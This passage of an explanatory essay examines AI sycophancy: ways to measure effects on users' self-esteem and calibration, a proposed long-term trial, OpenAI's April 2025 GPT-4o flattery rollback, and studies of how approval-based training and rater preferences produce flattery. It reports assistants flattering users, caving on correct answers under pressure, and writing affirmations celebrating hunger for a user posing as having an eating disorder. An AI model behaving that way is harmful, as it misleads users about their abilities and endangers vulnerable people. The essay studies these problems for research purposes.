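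The assistant should handle each judgement differently. To help the bookkeeper judge how good she is, it should assess her draft before rewriting it, and keep that assessment separate from its assessment of the rewrite. If it rewrites her ending and then praises her for a powerful story, it is flattering her for work it did. It could also compare her ending with what beginners usually write rather than with its own version. Playing down its own ability would protect her confidence only until she read a good story by a machine.

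Whether a user can say "I did this" about a story she wrote with an assistant depends on how they divided the work, and the assistant should describe that division accurately. It could say, for example, that the plot and the first four pages are hers and that it wrote the last two paragraphs. If it rewrote a passage, "I just polished it" would understate its part. If she wants the story to be her own, comments on the ending will usually help her more than a replacement, because she still decides what to change and writes it herself.

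Making her *feel* like the author is a less reliable goal. An assistant could write three endings and let her pick one, which might give her a sense of control even though she wrote none of them. Asianet Newsable's *Overreliance on AI makes you underconfident at work* reports that people who adjusted or rejected an AI's suggestions were more confident in their thinking and felt more ownership of their ideas. That study was correlational, and confident people may be quicker to reject suggestions.

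The assistant can't tell from a finished joint story whether she could write one alone, so it shouldn't assure her that she could. She would have to try it to find out. The assistant could suggest that she draft the next ending herself before seeing its version, or point out that she has asked it to write the last six. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback of this general kind, based on learners' own use of AI, and found that it reduced how much they handed over to the assistant.

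Many users would find this irritating, and for some tasks they would be right. The bookkeeper may not want to write cover letters unaided, and an assistant that made her practise would waste her time. But enjoyment is a poor guide to which tasks those are, since the professionals who copied and pasted enjoyed the task more and ended up less sure of themselves. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) lists a false sense of competence and a loss of ownership among the long-term harms that immediate ratings can miss. Before rewriting anything, the assistant could ask her whether she wants a better ending or wants to improve at writing endings herself.

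## Measuring changes in how users see themselves

Ratings of an assistant don't show how it affects the way people see themselves, so researchers have to measure that separately. Psychologists developed most of the tools for this long before chatbots existed. The table gives a reworded version of a typical question from each of the main tools.

| Measure | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Rosenberg scale (overall self-esteem) | Are you satisfied with yourself on the whole? |
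| State self-esteem | Do you feel as smart as other people right now? |
| Self-concept clarity | Do your beliefs about yourself often clash? |
| Contingencies of self-worth | Does your self-esteem depend on feeling attractive? |
| Better-than-average ratings | What percentage of people are less considerate than you? |
| Predicted against actual performance | How many of these 20 problems will you get right? |

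### What each measure detects

The sociologist Morris Rosenberg developed his self-esteem scale in the 1960s with 5,024 high school students in New York State. People agree or disagree with ten statements about themselves and receive a total score from 0 to 30. According to the University of Maryland's *Using Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, scores from the same people on two occasions typically correlate at 0.82 to 0.88. A measure this stable is better suited to detecting lasting changes than the effect of one conversation. UBC Sauder's *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* explains that the scale measures whether people feel "good enough", not whether they feel superior. If the bookkeeper already felt fine about herself and an assistant convinced her that she was a genius, her score might not change.

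Older self-esteem questionnaires could miss obvious reactions. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring State Self-Esteem* (Heatherton and Polivy, 1991) describes an experiment in which people received false IQ scores. Three measures of self-esteem showed no change, although the participants' relief or disappointment when they learned the scores were false was "both audible and visible".

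Heatherton and Polivy first tried rewording Rosenberg's statements to ask how people felt at that moment, but the scores hardly changed in experiments meant to alter self-esteem. They suspected that the scale was too general, since most such experiments target one part of the self-concept, such as by praising a story someone wrote. Their 20-item scale therefore has separate scores for performance, social self-esteem and appearance. These scores change in response to events such as failing a test, but a bad mood could lower them too. Earlier studies had found correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 between mood and self-esteem, so researchers who use the scale should also measure mood.

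The usual measure of self-concept clarity is a 12-item questionnaire, but someone who is confused about who she is may also misjudge how confused she is (Manchiraju, 2026, *Self-concept clarity*). *Structure and Validity of Self-Concept Clarity Measures* (DeMarree and Bobrowski, 2017) also reports a correlation of 0.59 between clarity and self-esteem among 347 people, so flattery could raise a clarity score just by making people feel better about themselves.

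Some other measures of clarity avoid this overlap. Researchers can time how quickly people decide whether a trait describes them, or ask for the highest and lowest rank they could plausibly hold on it. But the six measures that DeMarree and Bobrowski compared had a median correlation of only 0.09 with one another, so researchers who replace one measure with another may be studying something different.

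A contingency of self-worth is an area of life on which a person's self-esteem depends. The psychologist Jennifer Crocker and colleagues wrote a questionnaire covering seven of them, including appearance, academic competence and other people's approval. Ohio State University's *Contingencies of Self-Worth (CSW) Scale* advises against adding the seven scores together, because basing self-worth on external things such as approval tends to go with lower well-being, while basing it on internal ones such as virtue does not. The scores predict how people react to events. For example, college seniors who based their self-worth more on academic success had larger swings in self-esteem when graduate schools accepted or rejected them.

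None of the seven areas covers approval from an assistant, but researchers could adapt the questions. *Regulating Self-Image on Instagram* turned the items on approval into four statements about likes, comments and followers. A version for assistants could ask people how worthwhile they feel when an assistant praises their work, though some may not know and others may not want to admit it.

Better-than-average ratings measure the feelings of superiority that the Rosenberg scale leaves out. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples and found that the effect is larger when people compare themselves with the average person on one scale than when they rate themselves and the average person separately. Separate ratings are more useful for studying assistants because they distinguish a user who thinks more of herself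 from one who thinks less of everyone else.

Researchers need an outside standard to find out whether a person is right about herself. Suppose an editor gives five of the bookkeeper's stories 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. If she predicted 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, she overrated every story by two points but ranked them correctly. If she predicted 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, she was right on average but had the order backwards. Researchers should report both the average error and the correlation between her predictions and the editor's scores, since an assistant could change one without the other.

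This method only works for skills that someone can score, so it can't show whether she is as kind as she thinks. Asking people to rate their ability in general is a poor substitute for a test. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis of 22 meta-analyses in which these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with performance.

### Why self-esteem alone misleads

If researchers measured only self-esteem, the assistant whose flattery worked best would seem the best, and many of its users might agree. Crocker and Park (2011) cite a study in which college students valued boosts to their self-esteem more than their favourite food, being with friends or getting paid. But they also quote a 2003 review by Baumeister and colleagues, which concluded that the benefits of high self-esteem were mainly "enhanced initiative and pleasant feelings". Initiative helps the bookkeeper most if she has a reasonable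 idea of what she can do.

Her self-esteem could rise for good or bad reasons, and other measures can help researchers tell which. The table shows what they might find after she has used an assistant for three months.

| What happened | Self-esteem | How much she overrates her stories | Clarity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believed the flattery | Higher | More | Same or higher | Submits first drafts and ignores an editor's notes |
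| She became a better writer | Higher | No more than before | Higher | Tries harder stories and uses the notes |
| She came to need praise | Higher on evenings with praise, lower on others | Could go either way | Lower | Asks the assistant about every paragraph |
| She found out she had overrated herself | Same or lower | Less | Lower at first | Revises more |

Studies need to measure calibration as well as clarity, because flattery can give people a clear but false belief about themselves. Measuring calibration alone isn't enough either, since a person could predict all their scores correctly and still feel worthless.

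Researchers can also study a user's behaviour, so that they don't have to rely on what she says about herself. They can offer her a choice between an easy exercise and a harder one that would teach her more, as they did with the children at the museum, and count how often she picks the harder one. To test how she takes criticism, they can ask an editor to write six comments on her story, two of them deliberately bad, and see which ones she acts on. The bad comments help researchers tell whether she is open to criticism or just gives in to all of it.

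### A three-month study

The longest trials described so far lasted about four weeks and did not combine these measures. A better study would randomly assign adults to one of four groups for three months. Three groups would get assistants built on the same model, with the same friendly tone and a memory of earlier conversations:

- The flattering assistant would overpraise users' work and take their side, though no more than some commercial products do.
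- The neutral assistant would help with tasks and set out several points of view, without praising or criticizing.
- The candid assistant would name specific strengths and weaknesses.

Few people would give up AI for three months, so the fourth group would keep using whatever they already used. Comparing the flattering assistant and the candid assistant each with the neutral one would separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, which several earlier experiments could not do. Participants would bring their own work, plans and disagreements instead of choosing from a list of topics.

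| When | What researchers would collect |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Questionnaires, predictions and test scores, behavioural tasks, reports from acquaintances |
| Weeks 2, 7 and 12 | Four short prompts a day on the participant's phone |
| End of month 3 | Everything collected before the start |
| End of month 6, three months after the assigned assistant stops | Everything again |

At each prompt, the person would report how good she feels about herself right now, what mood she is in and whether she has used the assistant in the past hour. Her answers could reveal brief boosts in self-esteem that the three-week study would have missed. Researchers would also learn from them how much her self-esteem depends on praise, without having to ask her directly.

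Daily measurement is feasible, since participants in *Who Is Most Vulnerable to Social Rejection?* completed the full 20-item state self-esteem scale every evening for three weeks. But three months of constant questions might make people unusually preoccupied with their self-esteem, so participants would get prompts in only three of those weeks. Researchers also shouldn't treat the average of these answers as a person's general self-esteem, because Heatherton and Polivy mention a study in which ratings of this kind had little relation to the Rosenberg scale.

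Each participant would name two people who know her well, preferably from different parts of her life. Without knowing which assistant she had, they would rate how she takes criticism, whether she boasts and how well she judges her own work. Participants will tend to name friends who like them, but this should be equally true in every group.

The follow-up would test whether any change lasts after participants stop using the assistant that produced it. Most participants will have moved to another assistant by then, so researchers would need to record which one and how much they use it.

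#### Subgroups

Researchers should name the subgroups they will examine before they see any results. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if none exists. The subgroups should include adolescents, people with low self-esteem and heavy users.

The researchers should define heavy use by how much people used AI assistants before the study. Flattery might make people use an assistant more, so comparing people who became heavy users during the study would undo the benefit of random assignment.

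Deliberately flattering adolescents for three months would be hard to justify. They could instead join a parallel study that compares only the neutral and candid assistants, if they and a parent both consent. Adults need protection too, so an independent panel should be able to withdraw anyone who starts to develop grandiose beliefs.

### How many people it needs

The three-week study of a flattering chatbot could not rule out an effect of 0.10 standard deviations on how people rated themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the 5% threshold, researchers need about this many people in each group:

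*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For *d* = 0.10, *n* is about 1,570. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect one-third as large takes nine times as many people. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for only 380 people per group in their five-day trial because the smallest effect they wanted to detect was 0.30.

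Measuring self-esteem at the start of the study as well as the end reduces the number of participants needed. People who have high self-esteem at the end mostly had it at the start, and researchers can subtract this predictable part of the variation. If the two measurements have a correlation of *r*, researchers can multiply the required number of participants, *n*, by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, they need 1,570 × 0.51, or about 800.

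| Correlation with baseline | People per group at the end | People per group to recruit, if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 | 2,243 |
| 0.5 | 1,178 | 1,682 |
| 0.63 | 947 | 1,353 |
| 0.7 | 801 | 1,144 |
| 0.85 | 436 | 623 |

A reasonable guess is that questionnaire scores taken three months apart have a correlation of 0.7. Greenspace's *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale (ROSENBURG-SES)* cites older research that found 0.85 after two weeks and 0.63 after seven months. For the contingencies of self-worth, Crocker and Park (2003) report 0.63 to 0.89 over eight and a half months. A single choice between an easy and a hard exercise is probably much less stable, so researchers would have to repeat the behavioural tasks and average the results.

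If 30% of participants drop out, each of the four groups would need 1,144 recruits, or 4,576 in total. The 30% figure is also a guess. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study lost 15.7% of the people who used a chatbot and 10% of those who didn't. Fang and colleagues' four-week trial lost 61% of the people who enrolled. At that rate, each group would need about 2,070 recruits.

Recruiting extra participants can make up for the number who drop out, but those who stay may still differ from those who left. For example, if people who hate criticism stop using the candid assistant, its remaining users will seem unusually good at taking criticism. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using their assistant, and analyse everyone in the group they joined at the start.

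Detecting effects in subgroups takes more planning. If one participant in ten has low self-esteem, a group of 801 includes about 80 such people, too few to detect an effect much smaller than about 0.32. Researchers could recruit enough of them to make up half of each group. The study could then detect a difference of 0.20 between the effects on the two halves, for example if flattery lowered self-esteem by 0.10 in one and raised it by 0.10 in the other. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take four times as many people.

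Testing several outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers chose two main outcomes, such as self-esteem and overestimation, and tested each at a stricter 2.5% threshold, the required sample size would rise from 801 to about 970.

### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Developers can't run a trial of this size for every new model, so they also need tests that score the assistant's replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Cheng and colleagues use ELEPHANT, a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, to compare models' advice with advice from ordinary people. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that ELEPHANT counts a reply as sycophantic if it fails to question the user's account of a situation.

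It is easier to count affirming replies than to decide which ones are unwarranted, because some stories are good and some users are in the right. One way around this would be to give the assistant the same story many times, sometimes as the user's own work with a line about how much it means to her, and sometimes as a stranger's. Testers could then calculate

flattery = average rating as the user's work − average rating as a stranger's work

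The story is identical, so a consistent difference can't reflect its quality. But an assistant that overpraised everyone equally would score zero, so the testers would also need ratings from human editors.

Even a good score of this kind doesn't establish how a model affects users. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their chatbots on a benchmark before the study, had a language model judge samples of the conversations, and asked participants how validating their chatbot had been. All three checks confirmed that the chatbots behaved as intended, yet participants' ratings of themselves hardly differed. Halving a model's sycophancy score probably improves its advice, but may not change how users see themselves.

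To establish the link, researchers would have to compare many assistants and see whether users of the more sycophantic ones change more. Such a study needs many assistants as well as many people, because three assistants provide only three points of comparison, even with thousands of users each. Developers are best placed to run it because they produce many versions of each model. They should also score long conversations, because Ibrahim and colleagues warn that tests of a single reply won't capture the risks of sustained use.

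### What usage logs can add

Logs of real conversations can show things that people don't notice or report about themselves. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people said they had opened up about equally, whichever version of the assistant they used. But their messages suggested that those whose assistant remembered earlier conversations shared increasingly more personal information than the others.

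In the three-month study, researchers could use logs to track how often the bookkeeper asks for a verdict, whether she asks again after a lukewarm one, and how much of her own wording she keeps. They could compare these records with her answers to the prompts on her phone to see how closely her self-esteem follows the assistant's praise. But the logs cover only her use of this assistant. If she stops asking about her stories, she may have gained confidence, switched to another assistant or given up writing.

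A company could also use the chats to estimate each user's self-esteem, but these estimates could easily be wrong about individuals. Suppose a program correctly flags 80% of users with low self-esteem and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If one user in ten has low self-esteem, then among 1,000 users it will flag 80 correctly and 180 incorrectly, so most of the people it flags will not have low self-esteem.

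Accurate estimates would be more worrying in some ways. Akbulut and colleagues used a Gemini model to turn questionnaire scores into descriptions such as "likes mental challenges". They gave these to one group's assistant so it could personalize its advice. A company could just as easily tell an assistant that a user is insecure about her writing. The assistant might then take more care with her, or the company might use the information to sell her a course or keep her coming back for reassurance.

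Researchers should ask for permission to use people's chat logs separately from permission to survey them, and let people withhold their logs without leaving the study. Someone who pastes in a cover letter for editing hasn't agreed to a psychological assessment, and a sentence in the terms of service isn't meaningful consent. Researchers could convert messages into counts, delete the text, and keep the results away from the company's product and advertising teams. Deleting the text would also help protect friends and relatives whose details appear in the chats without their consent.

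Full disclosure at the start would spoil the experiment, because people who know that their assistant may be flattering them will judge its praise differently. Akbulut and colleagues waited until the end of their trial to tell participants its purpose and which group they had been in, then let them have their answers and messages permanently deleted. The three-month study could do the same, as long as people knew from the start that researchers were withholding some details. Some people will still refuse to share their logs, and they may include those who ask for reassurance many times a night and would be embarrassed for anyone to know.

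## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Long-term studies of users are rare, but companies constantly collect quick feedback on whether people liked a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this feedback more influence in training ChatGPT. It withdrew the updated version within days because the assistant had become too flattering.

OpenAI began releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed the change. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes ChatGPT agreeing with people on all kinds of prompts, including ones that called for pushback. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before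 each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the post had little substance and was more notable for being published at all. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on May 2, acknowledged that besides complimenting users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

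The update combined several changes, including newer data and different uses of memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and neither account describes training the same model with and without the clicks.

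Restoring the old version didn't end the flattery. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi on May 6, a week after the rollback.

### The tests that looked good

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |
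| Expert testers | Experienced staff talked to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

None of the offline evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to earn clicks by flattering people would look better on the test.

The only remaining evidence was the testers' impression, which they couldn't support with a number. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good.

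### How approval becomes flattery

In RLHF, developers train the assistant over many rounds to write replies that score well with a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. If the bookkeeper and people like her click thumbs-up slightly more often after praise, the reward model learns to score praise higher, whether or not their stories deserved it.

The repetition can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 59% of the time. A good reward model will score the flattering reply a little higher. An assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply will flatter people 100% of the time, even though people chose the less flattering reply 41% of the time.

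Developers usually combine several signals, so flattery also has to outweigh things like accuracy. With two signals, the total might be

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × clicks

where *w* is the weight given to clicks. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Say that a candid reply to the bookkeeper gets 8 on the main signal and 5 on clicks, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9.

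| Weight on clicks | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The candid reply scores highest until clicks count for a third of the total. A developer who raised the weight on clicks from 10% to 30% would see the same result and might conclude that clicks were harmless. Another small change could then reverse the result. This may be why each part of OpenAI's update looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

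### How much raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for this preference in ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers described pairs of replies by 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's views, and used these features to predict which reply the rater had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters tended to favour replies that matched the user's views.

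More recent work suggests the preference is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model score replies from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates them). The researchers compared the replies people chose with those they rejected.

| Ratings | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
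|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Anthropic's raters picked the more agreeable reply 59% of the time when the replies differed in agreeableness. The example above uses this figure. The raters often had good reason to prefer the agreeable reply, because the user was right.

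The three groups differed more when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Community Alignment's raters also preferred less agreeable replies, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. The other two sets had too few of these claims to compare. Like ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up, Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public judging replies to their own prompts, so thumbs-up clicks may favour agreement more than paid ratings do.

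However, most sycophancy may not come from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from example conversations, and then from people's preferences between replies. The table shows average scores on ELEPHANT, the benchmark for social sycophancy, where higher means more sycophantic.

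| Model | After learning to predict text | After example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from the example conversations. Across this benchmark and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do.

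These results don't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause, since the developers of these models used fixed sets of preferences rather than clicks from millions of users. People's approval could also have influenced training at an earlier stage. OpenAI says its example conversations come partly from existing models, and if people's ratings shaped those models, a new model may learn flattery from the examples.

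Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model whose judges had instructions that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

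### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Training on approval would do little harm if people approved of what helped them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, told one version to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no instructions. They first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

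| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The strongly sycophantic version gave up almost every correct answer under pressure, yet people found it more respectful and satisfying than the objective one. They hadn't seen the factual test, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate assistant. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and people may have disliked only the objective version's tone.

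Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default, so a company that relies on ratings has little reason to make this model more flattering. It does, however, have a reason not to make it more candid.

In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better, possibly because simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours left little room for improvement. The study shows that people don't always prefer the more accurate assistant, but it doesn't show that the less popular one helped them more.

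Hall and Hart came closer to measuring benefit in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and described by Lee (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

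When people say they learned something, they are still giving an opinion on the spot, and their longer answers could mean that they were defending themselves. A better test would be whether the relationships improved.

People also preferred sycophantic chatbots in other experiments. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot over two alternatives, and Fortune (2026) reports that 13% more of Cheng and colleagues' participants were likely to return to the sycophantic version than to the critical one.

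### What users approve of outside experiments

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls disempowerment in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, by making moral judgements for them, or by taking over personal decisions. Someone who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person would count as a moderate case of the second. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

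Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude more often validated what users already believed, including beliefs about their own identity and abilities, than invented facts, which it seldom did.

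The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Ratings were mixed when there were signs that harm had already happened. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average. People who had gone against their own values by acting on Claude's advice or moral judgements gave fewer, often because they had come to regret it. Users can only mark a conversation down for a harm they have noticed, and someone who has just become convinced of something false thinks the conversation went well.

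This doesn't prove that users rate replies more highly because the replies are disempowering. People who hand their decisions to Claude may already like it more, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Also, only some users leave ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce this preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as Claude's replies in general, so the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor counteracted it.

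### Users who want the praise

Many people liked behavior in GPT-4o that OpenAI had come to see as a fault. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested the loss of a model they found warmer, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Yang and colleagues describe a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

Some users enjoy the praise even though they recognize it as flattery. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, one user told Caddy (2026), "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". It would be condescending to say this person has been fooled. Adults may enjoy a compliment they don't believe, and the three-week trial found little sign that a flattering chatbot raised people's opinion of themselves.

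Validation can also comfort people in distress. Many people say they would rather have empathy from a human, but find an AI's replies more validating when they read both. *Do people want empathy from AI?* concludes that AI could supplement human empathy but not replace it. The comfort may also come with harm to people's offline relationships, since Petrova (2026) reports both effects together in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*. Sharma and colleagues add that someone in an acute crisis needs immediate safety first, and that an assistant could do harm by insisting they work things out themselves.

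However, an assistant can comfort users without flattering them. On the evening the bookkeeper gets a rejection letter, it can say that rejection hurts and leave her muddled ending for another day, without calling the editor a fool. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. By that standard, some of the warmth that people missed in GPT-4o was worth keeping.

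A thumbs-up doesn't record the user's reason for clicking it. The bookkeeper might click it because the assistant was kind to her or because it insulted the editor, and the training would reward either behavior.

### Flattery in late 2026

Newer models seem less likely to encourage the most extreme beliefs, as Moore and colleagues found when they replayed delusional conversations to GPT-5.4. But ordinary flattery is still common. In Naveed and Fain's tests, published in November 2026, the default GPT-5.4-mini validated users in 78% of its replies on the ELEPHANT benchmark and accepted their assumptions in 50%. Some of those users deserved validation, so these figures overstate the problem.

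A stricter test used 1,591 pairs of posts, where each pair described the same quarrel from opposite sides. In 25% of the pairs, GPT-5.4-mini told both people they were not in the wrong. It is a small model, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, so these figures may not apply to OpenAI's best assistants.

Models also differ widely in how easily they give way to users. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test of seven models, which affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. The test covered facts rather than users' opinions of themselves, but the range suggests that developers have considerable control over this tendency.

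Memory may make sycophancy worse. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory sometimes added to sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. Personal conversation may therefore encourage agreement even when it reveals nothing about the current user.

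In the test closest to the bookkeeper's situation, Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without the words "I wrote" in the prompt. When the two comments differed, the one on work the user claimed to have written was warmer 80% of the time, or 64% when the model was told to be objective. Both figures would be about 50% if authorship made no difference, so the instructions removed only about half of the bias. Developers who want to remove the rest will probably have to change what they reward in training.

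## Proposals to train assistants for users' long-term interests

Several groups of researchers want developers to reward assistants for how users fare later, as well as for what users approve of at the time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton and colleagues at Google, is the main statement of this view. Alignment means training an AI system to act on people's intentions and values. It is myopic when developers rely on immediate ratings, because they then assume that what a user prefers in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit her over months and years.

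Denton and colleagues sort the possible harms into four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, they contrast benefits that users notice at once, and will therefore reward, with risks that build up over many conversations. Under identity and agency, the benefits include exploring one's identity without fear of judgement and feeling competent at work. One risk is that a person who keeps asking an assistant instead of reflecting may stop trusting her own intuition and feel less like the author of her life. Another is that workers may think less of themselves when a machine gives everyone a skill they spent years acquiring. The bookkeeper could like every reply for a year and end up unable to judge a sentence without asking the assistant.

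Some of the evidence for this account is weaker than it sounds. Denton and colleagues write that "sustained engagement" can pull a user's self-concept toward a chatbot's personality, but the study they cite, by Li, Song and colleagues, involved a single conversation of about nine minutes. They cite two sources for the boost to workers' self-efficacy. In one of them, by Reich and Teeny, participants mostly looked at short pieces of work labelled as AI-made. Three weeks of advice from a flattering chatbot did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves. The case for a longer horizon therefore rests mainly on the fact that immediate ratings would miss such harms, and much less on proof that the harms are common.

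The proposal also lacks a method. Denton and colleagues say developers must state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values, but they leave those questions open. They give no formula, outcome measure or experiment, and they don't say how much weight to give the future against the present.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that developers aim directly at human flourishing, with users deciding what that means for them. It argues that a model can pass every safety test and still flatter people. It compares AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which studied illness for decades before it studied what makes a life go well. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller change. Companies would leave the ordinary assistant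 as it is for tasks like coding or summaries, and offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being.

### Approval plus a weighted forecast

The simplest objective that fits these proposals has two parts:

score = predicted approval + *w* × predicted delayed outcome

Suppose that approval is the chance that the bookkeeper will click thumbs-up. The delayed outcome is the change, three months later, in how well her opinion of her stories matches an editor's, with positive numbers meaning a closer match. The weight *w* sets how much the later result counts. In this invented example, a flattering reply has a predicted approval of 0.80 and a delayed outcome of −0.10, while a candid one has 0.70 and +0.05. The two scores are equal when

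0.80 − 0.10*w* = 0.70 + 0.05*w*

which gives *w* = 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67. Above that weight, the candid reply wins.

Now suppose the developer measures the delayed outcome by asking her how good she feels about herself. Flattery might raise her self-reported self-esteem by 0.10 and candour by 0.05. The flattering reply then scores 0.10 + 0.05*w* higher than the candid one, whatever the weight *w*.

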